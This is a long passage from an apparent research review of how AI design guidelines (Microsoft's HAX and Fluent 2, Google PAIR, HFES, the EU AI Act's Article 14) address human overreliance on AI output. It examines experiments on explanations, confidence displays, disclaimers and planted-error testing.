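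A guideline with no link to overreliance can still be useful. Efficient correction, for example, matters once a user has found an error. Vorvoreanu also says that Microsoft has been adding examples about appropriate reliance to its HAX Toolkit, a set of planning tools that includes the guidelines. Teams that use the whole toolkit should therefore get more help than they would from the list alone.

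#### When the remedies backfire

Microsoft warns that "many overreliance mitigations can backfire". Explanations can increase trust even when they are incorrect, and people can trust an answer more simply because it includes sources. Vorvoreanu attributes the effect of sources to the way AI products usually cite them, in the style of a research paper. This style suggests rigor that the output may not have, and people see less need to check something that looks like research.

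Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reviewed research on generative AI and found several measures that help reduce overreliance, including explanations designed to help users verify answers, first-person statements of uncertainty, and an AI system's critiques of its own answers. They think these measures work by making answers easier to verify. But they warn that the measures can increase overreliance in the wrong setting, and advise testing them for each product.

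This warning matters more than any single mitigation on the list, because it means a team cannot show that it has reduced overreliance by pointing to the features it added. Microsoft accepts this, calling evidence from user research "indispensable" and admitting that mitigating overreliance "isn't a solved problem".

Microsoft also names methods for evaluating each goal in the framework. Those for mental models include usability testing and heuristic evaluation, and those for signals are usability testing and cognitive walkthroughs, in which evaluators work through a task step by step as a user would. For verification, Microsoft recommends usability tests that measure task accuracy, time on task and satisfaction. Accuracy is the measure most likely to reveal overreliance, but only if some of the outputs in the test are wrong, and the framework has no instruction to include wrong ones. If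 every output were right, someone who accepted them all without reading would quickly get a perfect score. The report by Vorvoreanu and colleagues has further tips for user researchers on identifying and assessing overreliance.

### What earns points in Microsoft's design review

The Responsible AI page of Fluent 2, Microsoft's design system for its product interfaces, lists "Prevent overreliance on AI" as the third of five principles. Microsoft tells designers to put the approved disclaimer on all AI-generated content, to distinguish that content from everything else on the screen, and never to present it as fully reliable. Designers should also make sources and accuracy easy to verify, and create "friction points that encourage users to think critically before acting on AI output".

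The page describes its overall purpose in two ways: to build "appropriate trust" and, in the introduction, to ensure that "every interaction put in front of customers builds trust". An interaction that helps a tenant discover that the notice period in a summary is wrong should probably lower the tenant's trust in the summary, at least for a while. It would therefore serve the first purpose but not the second.

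Microsoft assesses designs by scoring each criterion from 0 to 3 and converting the total to a percentage. A design that gets at least 90% is ready to ship, and one below 75% fails. A score of 0 or 1 on overreliance also fails the design, whatever the total. The only other criterion with this rule is whether users know when an AI agent is active and how independently it can act. Neither Microsoft's 2019 guidelines nor IBM's principles have a comparable penalty.

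What the rule achieves depends on what separates a 1 from a 2. The scoring tables follow the order of the five principles. The table for overreliance comes after the two on expectations and before the one on user control, and its lowest score describes users who are "not aware of the need for verification". In condensed form, it reads:

| Score | Disclaimers | Sources and checking | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
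| 0 | Missing | Sources missing or incomplete | Users cannot monitor or manage actions |
| 1 | In some places; the interface does not motivate users to review content before accepting it | Sources incomplete | No criterion |
| 2 | On most outputs, though some may be incomplete or badly worded | Sources generally included; users can verify sources and accuracy | Users can monitor and manage actions with some difficulty |
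| 3 | Officially approved text on all outputs | All sources shown and linked to the exact place; checking is easy | Users can easily monitor and manage actions |

Friction is not mentioned at any scoring level. The closest wording is at a score of 1, where an interface is faulted for not motivating users to review content before accepting it. But the wording for a score of 2 is "disclaimer text for most AI outputs, motivating verification", so a disclaimer itself seems able to provide that motivation. A design with no friction points could therefore get the full 3 points, and an excellent forcing function would earn nothing extra, even though the same page includes an instruction to create friction.

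The table also has no criterion for whether users catch errors. "Users can easily verify" means only that users can check the output, and they may not. If the lease tool showed the approved disclaimer and linked the notice period to the right clause, it could score 3. The link would help tenants who clicked it and saw that the lease requires two months, but those who didn't would still give notice a month late, and the score would be the same.

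Convenience is a likely reason for this choice. Reviewers can quickly check any product for disclaimers and links, whereas a study with planted errors needs participants and careful preparation. Teams can also run such studies separately, as the overreliance framework encourages. But the automatic fail is Microsoft's strongest rule on overreliance, and a team can satisfy it without running such a study.

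Some measures that count toward a higher score in the table also have limits that Microsoft's own researchers have pointed out. Vorvoreanu calls notices such as "AI-generated content might be incorrect" the "warning sticker strategy" and considers them partially useful, because people seem to have learned the message, but says they usually don't mention that an answer may also be incomplete. Fluent 2 partly addresses this by advising designers to frame output as potentially incomplete. It doesn't address the finding that the mere presence of sources can raise trust, even though complete sources are necessary for the top score.

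One criterion elsewhere in the rubric comes close to endorsing overreliance. Under user control, a score of 2 covers designs in which users "can approve actions but without understanding the associated implications", and Microsoft labels this level as satisfying the minimum viable product. The top score requires that users can approve actions "meaningfully".

The rules on voice and tone could also discourage first-person statements of uncertainty, which Passi and colleagues found helpful in their 2024 review. The lowest score describes AI that uses "I" and "we", and the rules list "I think" among the phrases to avoid. The aim is sensible, because language that suggests feelings or friendship can inflate trust. But designers can't tell whether a lease tool may write "I'm not sure about the notice period". A reviewer might mark it down, or might allow it because a score of 2 permits first-person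 language that is "strictly functional and factual".

### Guidance from outside the companies

Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is much less confident about disclaimers. It compares disclaimers and terms of use to "may contain nuts" labels on food, which many people with allergies miss, and considers them unlikely to be effective alone. British government staff wrote the toolkit, drawing on the introduction of Assist, a generative AI tool used at more than 200 government organizations.

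The toolkit is just as cautious about relying on human review. In one of its invented scenarios, a hiring manager named Sarah has to check an AI tool's scores for job applications before choosing whom to interview. The tool gives a short rationale for each score. The scores and rationales all sound plausible, and Sarah assumes her employer would not supply an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing. The required check has no effect, even though the tool explains its scores.

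Government Communications concludes that reviewers need relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge an output. An interface designer can do little about time or authority. The toolkit is mainly for organizations that introduce AI tools, and it suggests telling staff which tasks need the most checking and giving them training they can apply to their own work. Its terms can be confusing because the risk category called "Technological Overreliance" is about choosing technical solutions for complex problems, while people's use of inaccurate AI output comes under "Quality Assurance".

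The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with technology, asks for better evidence than the companies do. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* contains 11 recommendations, seven of them for safety-critical uses such as aviation and healthcare. In those settings, developers would have to test a system with representative users in realistic conditions and demonstrate "the ability of human operators to detect AI performance deficiencies" and to take over in time to avoid an accident. The tests should account for operators who are distracted or not very alert.

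HFES also asks that such systems be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the AI is reliable and when it is not. The second condition matters because a good average can hide overreliance. For example, the monitoring aid in Skitka's simulation raised the students' overall score but would not have met HFES's standard in a real cockpit. This demanding standard would be excessive for a music app. Many tools, including the lease tool, fall between these two cases because their errors can be expensive without being dangerous, and HFES does not ask for these tests on them.

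HFES says people miss errors because they tend to anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it. If so, people who open a source link after reading the answer are not judging it completely afresh, which is relevant to the Fluent 2 rubric. HFES nevertheless recommends explanations and real-time information about the system's confidence, and is more optimistic about both than Microsoft's researchers are. It also argues that developers should be liable for how their systems perform, because users often know too little about a system's limits to compensate for them.

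European Union law also addresses automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. These people must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

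The obligation is therefore to make people aware of the bias, not to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a simple duty to notify. A paragraph about automation bias in the user manual might then be enough. They argue that the law should instead require effective measures that make the bias less likely. The first paragraph of Article 14 gives this view some support, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. But even a provider who accepted the stricter reading could not control every cause of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it also depends on workload and the working environment, which the organization using the system controls.

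They also object to pushing too hard against overreliance. A provider trying to avoid criticism might design a system to express doubt constantly, leading people to reject too many correct outputs. This underreliance would harm the organization and the people its decisions affect. Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because one wrong decision does not prove automation bias, and for many decisions nobody knows for certain what the right answer was.

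Article 14 does require one check. When certain systems identify a person from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. No other rule in the guidance discussed here makes verification a condition of using an AI output. Police, migration, border and asylum work is exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

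These obligations do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them for many high-risk systems in July 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment take effect on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028.

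European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that will largely determine what providers do, because under the Act, a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and the European Parliament listed the rest as still under development.

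## Would the tests used to validate guidelines detect overreliance?

Microsoft describes its 18 guidelines as evidence-based, and its researchers tested all of them in two studies. In the first, design practitioners looked for examples of the guidelines in popular products. In the second, people read short descriptions of imaginary products and rated them. Neither study recorded whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, so a guideline that increased overreliance could have done well in both.

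### Looking for guidelines in products

Heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators check an interface against a list of guidelines, is cheap because it needs no users. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen recommends only two or three evaluators if they know both usability work and the product. Evaluators could notice that the lease tool doesn't link the notice period to its source clause, but they could only guess how many tenants would believe a wrong notice period.

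To test their guidelines, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 people, mostly researchers, designers and interns, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each person examined one feature of a product they already knew. There were 20 products, two from each of ten categories: shopping recommendations, music recommendations, route planning, step counting, autocomplete, social media feeds, email filtering, voice-assistant reminders, photo albums and web search.

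For each guideline, the practitioners looked for places where the feature followed or broke it, and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". If they thought a guideline was irrelevant to the feature, they marked it "does not apply". Afterwards they rated how clearly each guideline was worded.

After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, Amershi and colleagues had 785 responses: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 cases of "does not apply". Practitioners found examples of nearly every guideline in nearly every product category, which is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to ordinary consumer products. The researchers set out to measure only relevance and clarity, and did not claim to show that following the guidelines helps people notice errors.

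An application of a guideline counted as long as the practitioner could see it. One navigation app got credit for explaining its choice of route because small text said the route was the fastest. The practitioner did not have to check whether this was true, and could have given the app the top rating even if the same label had appeared on a slower route and misled drivers.

Guideline 10, on scoping services when in doubt, was hard to judge for a related reason. One practitioner commented that assessing it requires using the product for a long time and perhaps knowing how it works internally. An evaluator who sees a single confident answer can't tell whether the system had little uncertainty or the designers hid it. This gap is serious because Guideline 10 is the guideline most able to protect users who don't suspect an error.

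The choice of products also limited what the study could reveal. None came from the high-risk fields for which Amershi and colleagues suggest specialized guidelines, and mistakes in most of these features do little harm or soon become obvious. Email filtering is an exception, because a filter can set aside an important message without the user finding out. But nobody asked the practitioners to check the filtered mail and count the important messages they would have missed.

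Adding a guideline about verification would help a little, since evaluators would then notice when a product never prompts users to check anything. They still could not tell whether the prompts work. The Fluent 2 rubric has the same problem because it awards points for disclaimers and links whether or not they work.

### Rating imaginary products

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) studied how following each guideline affects people's opinion of a product. It used 18 online surveys, one per guideline, with 1,300 participants in total. Each participant read about two fictional office products, such as slide editors or email programs, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. For Guideline 1, for example, both products had a feature that coaches people as they practice a presentation. One specified that it would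 give feedback on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language, while the other mentioned only helping to improve the user's "presentation style".

Half of the participants read that the products worked well "most of the time", and the other half that they "sometimes" did. Both groups read that the products sometimes made mistakes. Participants then rated each product on 13 seven-point scales:

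- feelings: in control, productive, secure, inadequate, uncertain
- trust: trust, reliability, suspicion, expectation of harm
- product quality: usefulness, performance, intention to use the product, willingness to recommend it

Participants also chose which product they would rather use and explained why. All of these measures are opinions or intentions. Li and colleagues left out ease of use, another standard measure, because people in their pilot studies could not judge it from a description. Participants only read about the products, so they had no chance to accept or reject a wrong answer.

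Two of the 18 surveys failed because participants did not notice the intended difference between the products. The results for the four guidelines most relevant to trust were:

| Guideline | Effect on trust | Preferred the product that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the system can do | Below 0.02 (negligible) | 55 of 64 |
| 2. How well it can do it | No result; survey discarded | No result |
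| 10. Scope services when in doubt | 0.09 (small) | 62 of 66 |
| 11. Why it did what it did | 0.14 (medium) | 64 of 65 |

The effects are measured in generalized eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from following or breaking the guideline. Each survey described a different product, so the figures do not show that one guideline raises trust more than another.

The missing result for Guideline 2 is unfortunate because it is about how often a system makes mistakes. One product introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like", and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 participants who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the products apart. Another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet a very similar phrase, "we think you'll like", earned the music app a top rating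 for Guideline 2 in the 2019 study. A heuristic evaluation can therefore count a phrase as a warning when most users would not recognize it as one.

The survey on Guideline 11 described two spreadsheet programs that recommended charts, one of which explained its recommendations. Participants trusted that program more, even though the description did not include the explanation itself. Li and colleagues call this kind of result concerning because users might trust a system just for offering an explanation, however uninformative. Some participants had the better reason that an explanation would help them check for errors.

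People can have good reason to trust a product more. In the survey on Guideline 10, both products completed words as the user typed. When the intended word was unclear, one offered a list of options and the other filled in its best guess. Choosing from a list should prevent some mistakes, and 31 of the 66 participants gave a reason like this for preferring it. They may have been right to trust that product more. The surveys could not show whether people with more trust would accept more wrong answers.

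### Trust in good and poor AI

A guideline that calibrates trust should raise it for a product that works well and lower it, or at least raise it less, for one that works badly. In the surveys, this would appear as an interaction between following the guideline and AI performance. In 13 of the 16 successful surveys, there was no significant interaction on any outcome. This doesn't establish that the guidelines raised trust by the same amount whether the AI was good or poor.

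Each survey had only about 65 participants, or roughly 32 for each level of performance. With so few people, a guideline could have raised trust noticeably more for the better product without the difference reaching statistical significance. To show that the effects were equal, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the true difference was almost certainly smaller. The two descriptions of performance were also nearly identical. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have been too weak, and that reading about mistakes did not replace being frustrated by them.

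Guideline 11 was one of the three exceptions. Offering an explanation raised trust more when the AI performed worse (p = 0.04), which is the reverse of calibration. Li and colleagues describe this as a way the guideline might mitigate the effects of poor performance. That might help a company worried about losing customers, but extra trust in an unreliable lease tool would harm the tenant unless the explanation also exposed the errors.

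The effect was tiny, however, and may well be due to chance. The researchers tested for interactions on 13 outcomes in 16 surveys, which makes 208 tests, and six of them had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about ten. (The paper describes the p-values as adjusted for multiple testing, but they match the unadjusted values for the test statistics it reports.)

The surveys could still be informative about overreliance if people's ratings predicted what they would do with a real product. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which attitudes measured with such descriptions did predict behavior, but those studies were about alcohol treatment and support for quitting smoking. They think it would be useful to test whether attitudes also predict behavior with computer systems.

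### Google's questions for users

A product team is more likely to talk to a few users than to run 18 surveys. Google PAIR suggests four questions for teams deciding whether to show a system's confidence. Users rate how much they trust a recommendation, say what questions they have about how the app arrived at it, and rate their satisfaction with the explanation. The other question is "What, if anything, would increase your trust in this recommendation?" None of the four covers what would reduce users' trust or whether they think the recommendation is right.

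Google PAIR offers these questions only as examples, and in the same chapter tells teams to help users calibrate their trust. The question about how the app arrived at its recommendation could reveal doubts. But a team could act on the answers to the last question, see the trust ratings rise, and never learn whether the recommendation warranted that trust. People also tend to dislike forcing functions, so they might give a low satisfaction rating to a design that helps them.

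The trust question would be much more useful if the team showed some users a good recommendation and others a bad one, without telling them which they got. If both groups reported about the same trust, the confidence display would probably not be helping users tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### When ratings and behavior disagree

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants gave higher trust ratings to the design that was worse for catching errors. Participants judged from photos of 24 meals whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each meal and was wrong about six of them. For half of the meals, it explained its recommendation with photos of four meals it presented as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients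 it had recognized. Once, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which an attentive participant could spot by comparing the photos.

The 65 participants who saw explanations saw both kinds:

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
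| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Since there were only two possible answers, overreliance was 37% with similar meals and 52% with ingredient lists. A team that asked users which version they trusted would have chosen ingredient lists, where users accepted more of the AI's errors. Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference either. Because the AI was right about most of the meals, accuracy works out to about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Interfaces A and B also differed greatly in overreliance but only slightly in accuracy.

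The ratings sometimes matched performance. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations, and they also answered correctly more often (74% vs. 68%).

Buçinca and colleagues also tried a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. They asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, a common way to test whether people understand a system. This time, participants trusted the version with similar meals more, reversing the earlier ranking, and they predicted the AI equally well with both versions. The researchers reason that people have to study the explanations to predict the AI's answer but can ignore them when making their own decisions.

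Their third study raises a doubt about ordinary usability tests. Eleven people did the real task in person while thinking aloud, a standard usability method. Eight preferred the similar meals, which matched the earlier results from the proxy task rather than those from the real one. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations acted as a forcing function by making people think harder about them. The sample, mostly graduate students, is too small to settle this. But if the researchers are right, a tenant might catch a wrong notice period in a usability lab and miss it at home.

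Newer research suggests that trust ratings are informative to some degree but can't replace a count of errors. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, describes a three-item trust questionnaire whose scores changed with the system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The review also notes that neither a high nor a low score is enough to establish good judgment. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking with an AI, and only their trust in its competence predicted reliance. A general question about trust may also measure how friendly the AI seems, so it would probably predict reliance less well.

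Trust surveys can also miss overreliance, because people who say they distrust AI may still rely on it heavily. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who said they distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They relied on it heavily anyway, apparently because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert. These findings come from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

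Some researchers still measure only intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a graphical tool for industrial decisions, and measures reliance by asking participants how willing they would be to use the system for later decisions. It did not count which recommendations they accepted. It is better to collect both, as did 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The count shows how many errors got through, and the ratings may help explain why. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) combines the two by having people rate their trust after each problem and comparing the rating with what they do on the next one.

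### Planting errors

The most direct way to detect overreliance is to plant known errors, as in Skitka's flight simulation and the meal experiment, and count how often people accept them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude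 that the chatbot's record made no difference in that case.

Participants' ratings of the chatbot mostly matched their behavior in these experiments, but sometimes reflected its poor quality when their behavior did not. The chatbot also had instructions to be persuasive, so 48% is not an estimate of how often people accept ordinary mistakes. The effect of feedback is more useful for anyone planning a test. If a team tells participants the right answer after each case, participants will learn to be careful in a way that users of most products can't. A tenant, for example, may not discover for months, if ever, that the notice period was wrong.

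A test of the lease tool could go like this:

1. Have a lawyer establish the right answers for a set of leases. Keep most of the tool's summaries correct, and plant errors in the rest that resemble its real mistakes, including omissions such as a missing clause.
2. Give participants a realistic task, such as writing the letter that ends the tenancy. Don't ask them to look for mistakes or to think aloud.
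3. Have a separate group do the same task without the tool, to find out how many mistakes people make by themselves. Asking everyone for a first answer would also reveal this, but it might reduce overreliance.
4. Count how many planted errors end up in the letters, and how often participants reject a summary that was right.
5. Tell participants about the errors at the end, so that nobody leaves with false beliefs about leases.

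The number of participants depends on how large a difference the team wants to detect. Suppose each participant sees one planted error and the team compares two versions of the tool. To tell overreliance of 70% from 30%, the rates for interfaces A and B, it would need roughly 25 participants per version. To tell 70% from 60%, it would need more than 350. (Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

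Planting more errors per person would make the test cheaper but less realistic. The AI in the experiment with meals was wrong a quarter of the time. If a real lease tool is wrong once in 50 summaries, its users have much less reason for suspicion than those participants did, so a test with frequent errors could underestimate overreliance. Simulating the AI, as seven of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did, lets researchers choose exactly where the errors fall, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own.

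The same method can test a guideline. A team would build one version of the tool that follows the guideline and one that doesn't, and give users of each both right and wrong summaries. Li and colleagues used a similar design, but their participants read that a product works well "sometimes" instead of responding to actual output. If the guideline helps, people should accept fewer of the wrong summaries and about as many of the right ones. If it only builds trust, they will accept more of both.

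## Do explanations, confidence displays and source links reduce overreliance?

In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's output, both correct and incorrect. Explanations, confidence displays and source links are still among the measures that guidelines recommend most often. All three can help people catch errors, but only under conditions that short guidelines usually leave out.

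### Explanations that persuade

An explanation should help users spot a wrong answer when the reasons are visibly bad. If the lease tool's explanation for a one-month notice period was that the deposit was one month's rent, the tenant would notice a problem. But a wrong answer can also come with reasons that sound good.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the early studies where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI did better alone than with a person's help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people defer to such a system would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanations.

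Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants working alone were right 82% of the time. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or, for the LSAT, gave a short argument for the answer.

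Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's choice tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which the overall average does not show. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after each question.

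Replacing the AI's explanations of reviews with ones written by a researcher made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed those low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Contrary to the general pattern, explanations improved performance on book reviews by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could have spotted most of those errors by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to be wary after seeing such obvious mistakes.

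### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people who accept a wrong answer along with its explanation have often decided, perhaps unconsciously, that checking is not worth the effort, rather than been convinced. In their cost-benefit account, a person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or just accept it, and an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, working out the fat content from a list of ingredients was probably about as hard as judging it from the photo, so the list gave people little reason to check.

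Vasconcelos and colleagues do not reduce their account to a formula, but a simple version shows what a designer can change. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *B* the benefit of avoiding it and *C* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose the lease tool gets one notice period in 50 wrong, and a mistake costs the tenant an extra month's rent of $1,500. A check that always reveals the error is then worth $30 on average. The tenant might reasonably decide not to read a 40-page lease for that, but reading one clause next to the summary would be worth the effort. However, people act on their own estimates of the risk and effort, and a tenant who thinks the tool is never wrong has no reason to check.

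Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. In the main studies, a simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, and whenever the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve the maze themselves. The researchers expected an improvement in medium mazes but did not find one. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw the path as an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the recommendation. When the path appeared as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct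 maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which supports the account's claim about benefits.

In a small exploratory study, one version of the interface turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people will reject an answer once they know it is wrong. But the interface had practically marked the error, and a product that can mark errors could usually correct them instead.

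The mazes were also unusually favorable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a flaw anyone could recognize. Errors can be harder to spot elsewhere. For example, a lease tool might support a wrong notice period by quoting a real clause that a later amendment replaced.

### Explanations that let people verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think this matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI arrived at its answer. Under Microsoft's Guideline 11, a system should explain why it did what it did, but that explanation may not help people verify the answer. The lease tool could truthfully report that the words "notice" and "month" influenced its answer, and the tenant would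 still not know whether one month was right.

They illustrate the difference with two explanations that both highlight text. One AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted biography, which confirms the answer. Another AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the classification is wrong because the review ends by calling the film terrible.

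Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other tasks, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, they did, but they did just as well without the explanations.

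This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves after the results were known. One of their five successes, a trivia experiment, counts as a failure in an earlier table by Bansal and colleagues, a team that included them both. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers predicted most of the results and deliberately varied how hard the explanation was to check.

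A check often tests only part of an AI's answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit may still be reachable. Similarly, a tenant can confirm that clause 12 requires one month's notice and still miss an amendment that changed it to two. Explanations also seldom reveal what a summary leaves out, because they explain what it contains.

Fok and Weld object to treating every accepted error as a failure of judgment. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, it is sensible for an unsure person to accept the AI's answer, even in the rare case when it is wrong. In the formula, *q* is too small to justify a check. Their objection is fair for highly reliable systems, but users of less reliable ones need some indication of which answers to check. Confidence displays are supposed to provide it.

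### Expressions of doubt

A confidence display can help by showing the user *q* for the current answer. It can backfire if the system is confident when it is wrong, or if the display leads people to reject right answers.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that showing numerical confidence improves performance. Participants did better with the AI's recommendation and confidence score than alone. But no group saw the recommendation without the score, so the score may have contributed nothing.

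Their own experiment is a better test, at least for doubt expressed in words. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong. In two of these three groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt. Everyone could also use the internet.

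| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a |
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by nine percentage points. Impersonal doubt raised it by four points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were less accurate than the people with no AI, nearly all of whom searched the web. First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system, which a team that tests for satisfaction would probably record as a drawback. Microsoft's Fluent 2 guidelines discourage AI from referring to itself as "I", although four of the study's five researchers worked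 at Microsoft.

In an exploratory analysis, expressions of doubt reduced the share of wrong answers that people in the first-person group accepted from 56% to 48%, but raised the share of right answers they rejected from 8% to 11%. Kim and colleagues had added these expressions to answers at random, so answers with them were wrong no more often than the others. The expressions could therefore make people more careful without helping them identify which answers were wrong.

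Expressing doubt at random prevents more errors than it causes when half of the answers are wrong, but not when the AI is fairly accurate. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and doubt has the same effects as in the experiment, expressing doubt about all 100 answers would prevent about 1.7 errors and cause 2.4 new ones. The two effects would be equal if the AI were right about 74% of the time. Expressing doubt about only the 20 wrong answers would prevent the same 1.7 errors without causing new ones, and would probably prevent more, because users would learn to take the doubt seriously. Whether a product can do this depends on the model. Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' own expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to their accuracy.

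The wording also makes a large difference. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". But in the medical experiment, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with first-person doubt. One likely reason is that a detailed answer with links followed the phrase, and some people may have found the details more persuasive than the warning.

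Experiments published in July 2026 suggest why it matters when an AI system doesn't show its uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with AI advice were less willing to answer "I don't know", chose answers that were more often wrong, and felt more confident. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, they also gave fewer correct answers than people without the AI, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right.

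Highlighting uncertain words, as Microsoft's overreliance framework suggests, has weaker support. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then see advice from a language model and answer again. Of the three measures they tested, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it worsened people's opinions of the advice. One problem is that the highlights mark uncertainty about words, not facts. A model might give "one month" and "30 days" similar probabilities even when both are wrong.

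### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is an easier way to express doubt, but because it is the same for every answer, it can at most remind users that *q* is not zero.

Bo and colleagues also tested a constant reminder to verify the model's answers. Of their three measures, only this one improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT. In general, the measures reduced overreliance by making people follow less of the advice, including the good advice. The LSAT result is encouraging, but that part of the experiment used just two questions. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, so they had already thought about the problem when they read the reminder.

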